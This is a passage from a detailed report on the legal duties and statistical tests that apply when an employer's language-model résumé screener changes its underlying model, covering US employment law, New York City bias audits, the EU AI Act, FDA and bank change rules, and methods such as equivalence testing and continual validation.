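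In *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) strongly opposes rescinding the guidelines. If the government rescinds them anyway, SIOP wants a modernized replacement, because employers would otherwise have to work out their duties from individual court cases and differing state rules.

*Griggs* is the hardest precedent for the Office to explain. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but Duke Power still lost because neither its diploma requirement nor its general intelligence test was "significantly related to successful job performance". The Office answers that those findings were controversial and that the risk of intentional discrimination in the case was serious. Even so, a presumption that aptitude tests are job-related is hard to reconcile with a decision that rejected one because it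 was not. But the Supreme Court may be willing to narrow the doctrine. In 2015 it warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, and in 2026 it narrowed a comparable part of the Voting Rights Act.

The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact binds the executive branch, so the Center for Workplace Compliance expects the EEOC to align its enforcement with it (*DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines*). The EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). The opinion doesn't bind courts or amend Title VII, so private applicants can still sue. Many states also have their own disparate-impact laws.

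The guidelines also remain in force for private employers for now. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates hiring by federal agencies, removed its references to them effective 31 July, as NT Lakis reports. OPM still requires agencies' selection practices to be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. The EEOC plans to rescind its own copy of the guidelines in two parts. In July, Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) found the interpretive part listed at the final-rule stage, although the EEOC had never published a proposal, and the recordkeeping part still at the proposal stage. By October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. As of early December, the EEOC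 appears not to have issued a final rescission.

The recordkeeping part requires employers to keep records that let them assess the impact of their selection procedures. Without those records, neither an employer nor a court can compare groups' selection rates before and after a model swap.

### A lawsuit after a swap

If a rejected applicant sues, the employer has to defend the practice that led to the rejection. If the new model scored the résumé, the old model's correlation of 0.30 with job performance is at best indirect evidence. Under the Office's reading, the employer hardly needs that evidence, because a résumé screener would presumably count as job-related whichever model it used. An employer that relies on this reading risks having the courts reject it.

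Two of the Office's stricter requirements could be easier for an applicant to meet after a swap. Proving that a practice caused a disparity is usually difficult because applicants differ in many ways. But if both models score the same 1,000 applications, any difference between their group selection rates comes from the models. The old model is also an existing alternative with less impact, and the employer's own study supports it.

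This argument is an inference from the statute, not an established rule, and it has weaknesses. The old model stops being an available alternative once the provider retires it. Until then, the employer can reply that the new model is cheaper or predicts performance better. An employer of this size will rarely have enough hires to prove which model predicts better. The Office would resolve that doubt in the employer's favor, since it holds that an applicant can't rely on an alternative whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

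Employers must also decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. The Office regards attention to racial outcomes as part of the problem, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates this decision. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to continue adverse-impact analysis and validation studies. That seems the safer course while private lawsuits remain possible.

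### New York City's annual audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from screening candidates in the city with an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

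For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, race and ethnicity category, and for combinations of them. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives an impact ratio, as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor can use the scoring rate, which is the rate at which people in a category score above the sample's median (quoted in Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*).

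The audit doesn't measure validity, so a screener that scored résumés at random could have excellent ratios. The audit also has no passing mark, and the law requires no specific action in response to the results, according to the city's FAQ, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

Whether a change looks serious can depend on the rate used. With the new model, the screener in the running example selects 34% of group A and 26% of group B, a ratio of 0.76, which is below four-fifths. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, about 55% of group A and 45% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.83, which is above four-fifths. The ratios differ because the scoring rate compares the groups at the median, while this employer's cutoff is near the top of the distribution.

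Under section 5-301 of the city's rules, *Bias Audit*, an employer must stop using a tool once more than a year has passed since its latest audit. The section doesn't separately require a new audit when the model changes. However, the law requires an audit of "such tool", and a strict reader could argue that a screener with a new model is a different, unaudited tool. The federal rules for borrowing a validity study have the same ambiguity.

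If the employer treats the tool as the same one after its model changes, an old audit can cover nearly a year of the new model's decisions. For example, if the auditor finishes on 1 March and the provider points the model's alias to a new model on 15 March, the employer can rely on the audit for another 50 weeks, during which about 960 people apply.

The next audit could also miss the change. Auditors normally work from historical data and use test data when there isn't enough. Suppose the swap came halfway through the year and each model scored 500 applicants. Pooling the results gives selection rates of 33% and 27%, for a ratio of 0.82, even though the model now in use has a ratio of 0.76. An auditor who knew the date of the swap could separate the two periods, but after a silent update nobody would know where to divide the data.

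### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses changed systems. It classifies AI that analyzes and filters job applications as high-risk, so these systems must meet requirements for risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must check that it meets those requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Providers of hiring systems do this themselves, without an outside body.

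The Act defines "provider" differently. The provider of a screener is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. This is the software vendor if the employer bought the screener, or the employer if it built its own. A company such as OpenAI or Mistral that supplies only the language model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

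Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer continues to use the system.

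An unplanned model swap meets the first condition and usually leaves the purpose alone, so the need for a new assessment usually depends on whether the swap affects compliance. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. An update like the one to Mistral Small, after which the model gave 93% of research proposals the same score, would surely affect compliance in a screener. Moving the same weights to faster servers probably wouldn't. In the many cases in between, a provider has to test the new model to find out whether a new assessment is needed. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, say that changes such as a new operating system or software architecture may affect compliance, and replacing the language model seems at least as significant.

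**Changes planned in advance.** Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after launch if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. The definition in Article 3(23) also excludes planned changes but doesn't mention learning systems, so a provider could argue that a planned model replacement is exempt too.

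Writing "we will upgrade to newer models" in the documentation should not be enough, because nobody can assess the compliance of a model that doesn't exist yet. A vendor would have a much stronger case if it specified the kind of replacement, the tests the new model must pass and the results that would stop the release. Whether that is enough for a change of model is still open to interpretation.

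If the supplier changes the model, the screener's provider remains responsible for the screener. Article 25 requires the two companies to have a written agreement on the information and technical access the screener's provider needs to comply. General-purpose model providers must also keep their documentation for downstream companies up to date. These duties help, but neither guarantees that a particular customer will hear of a change before it happens.

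Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a system becomes its provider. An employer that selects another model in a purchased screener's settings could therefore take on the vendor's legal duties, including the conformity assessment.

The Act originally applied these high-risk rules to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A model swap after that date could therefore bring an older screener under the high-risk rules for the first time.

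### Medical devices with approved plans for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes ahead of time, though it doesn't regulate hiring. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

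The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, any retraining, the performance tests and their acceptance criteria, and how users will receive the update. The modifications have to be specific enough to verify, and the device must keep its intended use. If an update fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan.

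An equivalent plan for the résumé screener could let the employer move to the provider's next pinned snapshot if that snapshot passed stated tests on saved applications. The employer would have to set the acceptance criteria before seeing the new model's scores, so it couldn't relax them for a model it had already decided to buy. But it would have weaker test evidence than a maker of tumor-detection devices, which can test an update on old scans with known biopsy results. The employer doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed in the job.

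A plan also can't authorize an update that the manufacturer doesn't know about. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for medical devices have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that a supplier will notify the manufacturer before making changes that affect whether its product still meets the manufacturer's requirements. An employer that rents a model under ordinary commercial terms has no comparable agreement.

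### Model risk in banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator, issued guidance on the statistical models banks use to approve loans and estimate losses. To manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused, the guidance called for banks to validate it before use, monitor it afterward, review it at least once a year, and validate material changes to it.

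For adjusted models, the 2011 guidance described a parallel outcomes analysis, in which the bank runs both the original and adjusted models and compares their predictions with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model doesn't outperform the original, it probably needs more work before replacing the original. This standard is more demanding than checking whether the two models agree. An employer could do the equivalent by comparing both models' scores for past hires with those hires' performance.

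The guidance held banks responsible for models they bought from vendors, even when the vendor kept the details secret. A bank was supposed to get test results from the vendor, check the model's performance on its own customers, and plan for when the vendor stopped supporting it. If a vendor changed a model without telling the bank, the bank would therefore be responsible for detecting the change by monitoring the model's results.

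The regulators replaced this text in April 2026, and the new guidance excludes generative AI. It covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads loan applications. The guidance therefore no longer applies to the models that providers replace most often. Banks can still apply the older principles voluntarily, and they still have a general duty to operate safely and soundly.

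| Rule | What triggers new evidence | Who must produce it | Does it catch a silent provider update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII and the Uniform Guidelines | Adverse impact, whatever its cause | The employer; in court, the applicant must first prove the impact | Only if the update widens the gap between groups and someone measures it |
| Title VII as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | Proof that a practice caused the gap; a rational business purpose is then enough | Mainly the applicant | Very unlikely |
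| Local Law 144 | A year since the last bias audit | The employer, through an independent auditor | Not before the next audit, and pooled data may hide it even then |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The screener's provider, or a deployer that makes the change itself | Only if the screener's provider hears of it or detects it |
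| FDA change control plans | A planned change requires the tests in the plan; a significant change outside it requires a new application | The device manufacturer | Not through the plan; a supplier agreement may require notice |
| Bank guidance of 2011, since replaced | A material change, with a review at least once a year | The bank, including for vendors' models | Possibly, through monitoring of results |
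| Bank guidance of 2026 | None for generative AI, which is outside its scope | Nobody, for generative AI | No |

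## Tests to run before a new model takes over

Under the 2011 bank guidance, an adjusted model was judged by actual outcomes. For the résumé screener, the most obvious way to do this is a new criterion-related study of people hired with the new model, but very few employers hire enough people to learn much from one.

### Why a new outcome study takes too long

Suppose the new model's validity is really 0.20 instead of 0.30, and the employer tries to discover this by comparing people hired under each model. Correlations are awkward to compare directly because their sampling error depends on their size. Fisher's transformation removes most of that dependence:

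*z*(*r*) = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

The result has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of people. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.3095, and 0.20 becomes 0.2027. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, it has to be 1.960 + 0.842 standard errors wide. Since both correlations have sampling error, the number of people needed under each model is

*n* = 2 × ((1.960 + 0.842)/(0.3095 − 0.2027))² + 3, or about 1,380.

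At 100 hires a year, that would take almost 14 years under the new model, plus another year for the last ratings. An employer with 1,000 hires a year would still wait nearly two and a half years. By comparison, OpenAI's first GPT-5 snapshot will have been available for 16 months when it shuts down.

Even 1,380 hires are too few if the correlations of 0.30 and 0.20 are for all applicants. The employer can hire only from the 300 highest scorers, and among them the correlations shrink to about 0.16 and 0.10. Detecting that smaller difference would take nearly 5,000 hires under each model.

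### Rescoring people whose performance is known

An employer can use a new model to score résumés it received years ago, including those of people whose performance is already on record, whereas adopting a new written test requires finding people to take it.

Suppose the employer has kept the applications of 400 people it hired over four years, along with their ratings. It scores all 400 with the new model and compares the two models' correlations with performance. Because the same people supply both correlations, the calculation changes. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, describes ten tests for this situation. In the one by Dunn and Clark, the 2 in the formula above becomes 2 − 2*c*, where

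*c* = [*b*(1 − *a*² − *v*²) − ½*av*(1 − *a*² − *v*² − *b*²)] / [(1 − *a*²)(1 − *v*²)].

Here *a* and *v* are the old and new validities, and *b* is the correlation between the two models' scores. For validities of 0.30 and 0.20 among the people hired, the employer needs the following numbers:

| Correlation between old and new scores among past hires | Past hires needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 723 |
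| 0.73 | 395 |
| 0.80 | 294 |
| 0.90 | 149 |

Rescoring needs fewer people because much of the sampling error cancels. If several hires with strong résumés happened to have a bad year, both models' correlations fall and the difference between them barely changes. The more similar the two models' scores are, the more error they share. The running example's correlation of 0.90 among all applicants corresponds to the table's row for 0.73.

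With 100 rated hires instead of 400, rescoring would detect the fall only about 29% of the time, but comparing 100 people hired under one model with 100 hired under the other would detect it only about 11% of the time. The choice of test matters too. In simulations, García-Pérez found five of the ten tests inadvisable because their false-alarm rates could be far from 5%, and none of the other five worked well for every kind of non-normal data. A model that gives many applicants the same score produces such data.

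Only applicants the old model ranked highly have outcomes, so comparing the two models on those outcomes favors the new one, though only slightly if the models are similar. Suppose both have a validity of 0.30 among all applicants, and their scores correlate 0.90. Among the 300 applicants the old model ranked highest, its validity appears to be 0.160 and the new model's 0.165. If the scores correlate only 0.60, the new model's apparent validity rises to 0.20, a quarter higher than the old model's, even though the two are equally valid.

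Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give Thorndike's correction for a score that did not itself decide who got in. In the employer's terms,

corrected new validity = (*r*<sub>new</sub> + *b* *r*<sub>old</sub> *k*) / √((1 + *b*²*k*)(1 + *r*<sub>old</sub>²*k*)),

where every correlation comes from the people selected, and *k* is the variance of old scores among all applicants divided by their variance among those people, minus 1. In the example *k* is 2.78, and putting in 0.165, 0.160 and 0.73 recovers the true 0.30. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter at every score. For a yes-or-no outcome such as staying a year, Pfaffel and colleagues got more accurate results from multiple imputation, which fills in the missing outcomes many times with plausible values and averages the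 estimates.

A correction that is right on average can still be far off in a single case. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated selecting 100 people from 1,000 applicants, the same number the employer hires each year. The better methods were nearly unbiased, but their typical error was about 0.10, as large as the drop in validity the employer hopes to detect. The simulated test had a validity of 0.60, and these corrections are less accurate when validity is lower.

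They also assume that the recorded scores explain who is missing. But the interviewers who picked 100 of the 300 people may have had reasons that were never recorded, and if they chose well, those reasons predict performance. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a study of learner drivers that avoided the problem by letting people who had failed the theory test take the practical test. An employer could do something similar by interviewing a few randomly chosen low scorers each year and hiring some of them, if it can bear the cost.

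**Contaminated or outdated cases.** A model trained in 2026 may have read about the later careers of people who applied in 2022. If it recognizes the résumé of someone who now runs a regional sales team, its high score reflects hindsight. Asking the model whether it recognizes a résumé is not a reliable check. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, Gemma 3 claimed to recognize a proposal 36% of the time but could not back up the claim. Disguising the titles cut the new Qwen's verified recognition from 29% to 3%, so removing names and other identifying details from résumés should help. The safest cases are people hired after the model's training data ends, but they usually have no one-year ratings yet when the model comes out.

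Old applications may also come from a time when fewer people wrote them with chatbots. A model that overrates polished prose could do well on the hires of 2022 and badly on this year's applicants. So the employer should check the results for its most recent hires separately, even though there will be too few to support firm conclusions, and also compare the two models on current applications that have no outcomes.

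### An acceptance test of about 200 calls

Before spending time on past hires, an employer can run a small test to rule out a plainly unsuitable model. Zhang and Yang propose one based on their experiment with research proposals. The model scores each of that experiment's 48 anchors three times. They estimate that the test takes about 200 calls, although scoring every anchor three times with both versions takes 288.

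| Check, in order | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new model lost resolution? | More than half of its scores are the same number, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold it |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Rescore the cases with the new model, or keep the old one |
| Has only the scale shifted? | More than 10% of anchors cross the line between accept and reject | Calibrate the scores on the anchors |

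Running the tests in this sequence prevents useless repairs, because calibration can't restore lost resolution or the original order. The first check needs both triggers because separation is unstable near its threshold. The new Mistral's separation was 0.24, and when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, the separation trigger alone caught the collapse only 51% of the time. The other trigger, the share of identical scores, was about 90%, which clearly showed the collapse.

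Zhang and Yang then tested their thresholds on two pairs of commercial models that they hadn't used to set them. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 and still separated sound from flawed anchors well (3.11, down from 3.52). DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash, and separation improved from 1.78 to 2.12. In the GPT pair, 12.5% of anchors crossed the line, and in the DeepSeek pair 16.7% did, so both swaps called for calibration.

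A larger run with 220 proposals confirmed that the GPT pair needed attention, but it also showed that the anchor figures were rough. The shift was 0.73 standard deviations, not the 0.45 measured on the anchors. The two versions reached different decisions on 33% of proposals before calibration and 19% after it. There was no such follow-up for DeepSeek.

The verdict on the GPT pair is also doubtful by the test's own logic. For the commercial pairs, Zhang and Yang had fixed only the separation and 10% thresholds in advance. They skipped the check for a changed order, but they report the figures for it. On the anchors, the rankings of the two GPT versions had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, a statistic that compares how many pairs of proposals two rankings put in the same order and in opposite orders. Two runs of the same version reached 0.89 and 0.92. Agreement was therefore slightly lower between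 versions than between runs of the same version, and under the table that result calls for rescoring, not calibration.

The thresholds are conventions that Zhang and Yang wrote down after seeing data from the open-weight models. A difference of a few anchors can also change the verdict. For the GPT pair, six of 48 anchors crossed the line, and with four the verdict would have been different. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger check whenever a result falls close to a threshold. For healthy models, about 24 anchors are enough, provided they include known good and bad cases. When they drew eight anchors without regard to quality, 62% of the draws could not measure separation.

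The new Mistral failed on proposals but worked on code, so an employer would have to build its own anchors from résumés. It should include many applications that score near its cutoff, because two models are least likely to disagree on obviously strong or weak résumés. A model that passes all three checks can still fail to predict job performance.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

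Suppose the employer runs both models on this year's 1,000 applications and 90 of the 300 names on the interview list change. Group A gains 10 interviews and group B loses 10, as in the earlier example. If joiners and leavers were equally likely to come from either group, chance would typically produce a net shift of 6 or 7 interviews in either direction. A shift of 10 therefore has a *p*-value of about 0.14. The employer could truthfully report no significant change in group selection rates, even though the ratio between them had fallen from 0.875 to 0.76.

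A nonsignificant result means only that the data would not be surprising if nothing had changed. With few cases, the same data might be just as unsurprising after a large change. Professionals often misread such a result as showing no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant test. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) give an example with made-up data in *cocor*, their free software for comparing correlations, and its numbers are close to the screener's. A correlation of 0.32 among 291 people and one of 0.20 among 334 others do not differ significantly (*p* = 0.11). But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.26, so the second correlation could be anywhere from 0.03 higher than the first to 0.26 lower.

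Equivalence testing presumes that the new model changes the results by enough to matter until the data show otherwise. The employer first names the smallest change that would matter, called the margin. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject an increase that large and one to reject a decrease that large. If it can reject both, it may treat the models as equivalent for that purpose. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. In the 10-interview example, that interval runs from about −1 to 21. It includes zero but also extends past seven, a shift large enough to break the four-fifths rule, so the data establish neither a change nor its absence.

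*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test can show that a difference is exactly zero. The conclusion therefore depends on the margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter. For back pain rated on a 100-millimeter line, researchers have used a margin of 9 millimeters because patients begin to say they feel slightly better after a change of that size. Hiring has no agreed margin.

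### Setting the margins

The employer should write its margins down before it sees any of the new model's scores. It needs at least three.

**Validity.** Only a fall in validity matters here, so one of the two tests is enough. The employer can base the margin on how much performance it would lose. The top 30% of applicants by score would outperform the average applicant by 0.35 standard deviations at a validity of 0.30, 0.29 at 0.25, and 0.23 at 0.20. An employer might accept a fall to 0.25 but not to 0.20. If both models have a validity of 0.30 and their scores correlate 0.73 among past hires, an 80% chance of ruling out a fall to 0.20 takes about 320 hires, while the same chance of ruling out a fall to 0.25 takes about 1,240. With 100 hires, the employer would have that chance only for a fall to about 0.12 or lower.

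Lakens suggests that when nothing else fixes the margin, researchers can use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. For an employer with 100 hires, that would mean calling a model equivalent even after it had lost more than half its validity. The margin reflects what the data can show, but an employer with a margin that wide should not claim equivalence. The standard equivalence test for whether a correlation is negligible also does not keep its stated error rate when both the sample and the margin are small, according to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*.

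**Overlap of the selected group.** The benchmark is the overlap between two runs of the old model. With a reliability of 0.80, two runs would share about 211 of their 300 names, or 70%, so it would be unreasonable to require 90% from the new model. A reasonable rule is that the overlap between the old and new models may be at most 10 percentage points lower than this benchmark, which allows about 30 more changed names. One year's 1,000 applications are roughly enough to test this. Averaging five scorings per applicant raises the benchmark to about 86% and makes a real change easier to detect, but the employer should then use averages in its decisions too.

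**Group selection rates.** The four-fifths rule provides a natural limit on how far the gap between the groups' selection rates can widen. The old model selected 32% of one group and 28% of the other. At an overall rate of 30%, the ratio falls to 0.80 when the gap widens from 4 points to about 6.7, so the margin is 2.7 points. If the swap changes 30% of the names but doesn't favor either group, the employer needs about 6,300 applications for an 80% chance of ruling out a 2.7-point increase in the gap.

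| What must hold | Margin in the example | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Validity among past hires | No fall from 0.30 to 0.20 | About 320 rated hires |
| Overlap of the top 300 | At most 10 points below two runs of the old model | About 1,000 applications |
| Gap between group selection rates | Widens by less than 2.7 points | About 6,300 applications |

Measuring the overlap and the group rates doesn't require outcomes, so rejected applicants count too, and six years of stored applications would nearly satisfy the last row. But if a truly equivalent model has an 80% chance of meeting each of the three requirements, and the results are independent, it has only about a 50% chance of meeting all three.

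### Running both models side by side

A side-by-side run tests the new model on a live hiring round, which can show things that stored cases can't. The old model keeps making the decisions while the new one scores the same applications as they arrive. Recruiters and supervisors don't see the new scores, so those scores can't influence hiring or later ratings. The scoring also stays standardized because the old model is used for every applicant, which wouldn't be true if half the applicants were sent to each model.

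The side-by-side run tests the new model on this year's résumés, with the live prompt, settings and software. It also catches ordinary failures, such as answers that the scoring rule can't extract a number from. Chishti and colleagues propose release gates for this purpose. The deployer sorts its test cases by type of risk, sets a minimum result for each type and runs every case several times. It blocks the update if any type falls below its minimum, even if the overall average is good. Their example minimums for a coding assistant are a pass rate above 95% on database code, perfect formatting and no security violations.

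The researchers admit they chose their thresholds by intuition. Requiring perfect formatting, for instance, is strict, because a model that formats 99% of its answers correctly has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. If the new model misses a threshold, they suggest options such as adapting the prompt, changing the workflow or switching to a fallback. Changing a screener's prompt means starting the comparison again.

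An employer can't learn much about job performance from a side-by-side run. Suppose the two lists share 210 names and the employer interviews all 390 people who are on at least one of them. The models can be compared only on the 90 people unique to each list. If the employer hires 100 of the 390, about 23 will come from each of those groups, and the employer could reliably detect only a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations in performance. The difference between two screeners with similar validity will be much smaller.

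### When the old model is already gone

If the provider has retired or silently replaced the old model, the employer can no longer run it on new applications. But if the employer saved the old scores and the exact inputs, it can have the new model score the same applications and make most of the comparisons above. Facchini compared retired models with their successors this way.

If the employer saved only one score per applicant, the two models are harder to compare because it can't separate the old model's random error from real disagreement. A reliability estimate in the validation file helps correct for that error. If the old scores had a reliability of 0.80, even a noise-free model with identical judgment would correlate only √0.80, or 0.89, with them. An observed correlation of 0.80 with the new model's averaged scores would imply a correlation of about 0.80/0.89, or 0.89, between the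 underlying judgments. The employer also needs the old scores of the people it rejected, because Thorndike's correction requires the spread of scores among all applicants.

Without old scores, the employer has to treat the new model as a new selection procedure. The employer can still use the model to score past hires and correlate those scores with the hires' ratings. A correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.47 with 100 hires, and 0.21 to 0.39 with 400. That would be direct evidence about the model now in use, but an employer that kept neither the applications nor the ratings would have to start collecting both and wait a year for the first result.

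## Matching the evidence to the kind of change

Running all of these tests after every change would be wasteful, because some changes, such as a new log format, can't affect who gets an interview. Switching to a model from another provider, however, may alter half the interview list. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) sorts changes into six kinds and states what evidence each needs. The paper covers AI systems that run statistical tests, so an employer can't adopt its scheme unchanged.

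### A guarantee that outlasts updates

Sun and colleagues study systems that make yes-or-no decisions from data, such as whether a generic drug delivers the same exposure as the original. In that example, a false positive means declaring two drugs equivalent when they aren't. Statisticians usually cap the false positive rate at 5%, but they prove the cap for a fixed procedure. An AI analyst becomes a different procedure whenever someone edits its prompt, adds a tool or swaps its model, and Sun and colleagues also count a provider's unannounced update as a new version.

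Their method, continual validation, has four steps for each proposed update:

1. Freeze the new version.
2. Simulate fresh datasets for which "yes" is the wrong answer, in many scenarios that differ in sample size, dropout and so on.
3. Run the new version and a fixed reference analysis, usually the standard statistical procedure, on the same datasets.
4. Deploy the new version only if the upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is at most 4.52% in every scenario.

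The limit is 4.52% rather than 5% to leave room for mistakes in the validation itself. The method allows a 0.5% chance of ever deploying a version that exceeds the limit, and 0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005 ≈ 0.05. To keep that chance within 0.5% over any number of updates, the method gives the *r*th update a share of it proportional to 1/*r*², because those shares add up to a finite total. An update uses up its share even if it fails validation, so developers can't keep resubmitting at the same odds until one passes by chance.

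In experiments on drug studies and on tests of new shopping-app features, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the ten rounds 20 times. False-positive rates reached 9.8% for the drug studies and 18.3% for the app without validation, but never exceeded 4.5% with it.

| Kind of change | Example | Evidence needed | Source of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
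| Cannot change any decision | Logging, report formatting | Proof that identical code runs on identical inputs | The version it replaces |
| Keeps the allowed paths to a decision | Model swap, prompt edit, provider update | None, once all the paths have passed validation together | The combined rule for all paths |
| Can only turn a "yes" into a referral to a human | Stricter referral rule, human veto | None | The version it replaces |
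| Gives a "yes" only where the reference analysis does | Extra check that can only block | Proof from the way the version works | The reference analysis |
| Chooses among validated analyses on independent information | Choice by the study design in the protocol | Validation of every analysis | The set of analyses |
| Anything else | New exclusion rule, new input | Full validation on newly simulated data | Its own validation |

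Most of the inherited guarantees rest on the argument that a new version can't have more false positives than a validated version if it gives a "yes" only in cases where the validated version also would. The guarantee extends only to the scenarios in which the validated version passed.

Choosing among validated analyses needs more care, because the choice must rest on information that is independent of the statistics the analyses use. Sun and colleagues tried a rule that used a diagnostic to pick one of two survival tests. Although the rule was fixed in advance and each test ran at a 4% level, the rule's false-positive rate was 5.5%, because the diagnostic came from the same trial data as the tests.

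### When a model swap needs no new evidence

In this scheme, a model swap needs no new validation evidence if the software confines the model to a fixed set of allowed paths. Each path ends in a decision that ordinary code computes from the data. The model picks the path but calculates nothing that enters the decision.

The validator tests an "any-path rule", which gives a "yes" whenever at least one allowed path would. Whichever allowed path a model picks, any false positive it produces is also a false positive under this rule. No model can therefore have a higher false-positive rate than the rule, including one that a provider substitutes without notice.

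In one example, Sun and colleagues combined two survival tests, each run at half the usual significance level, and the any-path rule had a false-positive rate of 3.4%. They compared three ways of choosing between the tests. The false-positive rate was 2.4% with a diagnostic, 2.2% with a coin toss, and 3.4% with an adversary that always picked a test with a positive result. The chance of detecting a treatment that works varied much more, from 48% with the coin toss to 63% with the adversary. A swap can therefore preserve the guarantee and still make the system noticeably worse at detecting real effects.

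Without such confinement, a swap can push the error rate far above its target. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised a hypothesis-testing agent's estimated false-positive rate from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%.

The résumé screener's model isn't confined in this way, because it produces the score and could give any résumé any score from 0 to 100. If the employer used a fixed cutoff, the any-path rule would pass every applicant, and the ceiling on false positives would be 100%.

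The employer could redesign the screener so that fixed code scores the answers on a structured application form and the model can only refer doubtful cases to a recruiter. A new model then couldn't pass anyone the code would reject, which limits false positives. But it might still refer far more applicants from one group than from another. Nor does the limit establish validity, since an invalid screener that rejected everyone would also meet it. The limit would no longer hold if the model extracted years of experience from the résumé for the code to score, because the model's output would then affect the score.

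The employer also can't use simulation the way a statistician can when generating a drug study in which the products truly differ, because nobody can simulate an applicant who is certain to do badly in the job. The closest substitute is constructed résumés with missing qualifications.

Cost is another obstacle. A session with the full drug-study agent cost about $1.50, so running it on the 500,000 simulated studies for one scenario would have cost about $750,000. Sun and colleagues avoided this by running the decision code without the language model. An employer can't do that if the model's judgment is the decision rule.

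### Proposals for when to test again

Continual validation depends on the validator seeing each update before it takes effect. A fully validated version must therefore use a fixed model snapshot, but providers can still change the infrastructure around it. Other proposals give more detail on when a deployer should re-examine the pipeline.

Facchini first asks whether the property of interest belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and who controls changes to the model. If many models share a bias and a provider controls the changes, the bias persists after a model is replaced, but evidence about that model no longer applies. Facchini suggests auditing the whole class, meaning a provider's successive models, so that the finding still applies after a replacement. Facchini also suggests giving the deployer back some control through stable versions, binding notice periods and a record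 in every response of which model produced it.

A class audit is affordable. Facchini's took 5,400 calls per model and pitch, which would cost about $22 at the average price per call in Sunkavalli's essay study. But a shared tendency can change in size and form from one model to the next, as DeepSeek's elite premium did, so a class audit could show the employer that models tend to favor group A, but not whether the current ratio of selection rates is 0.875 or 0.76.

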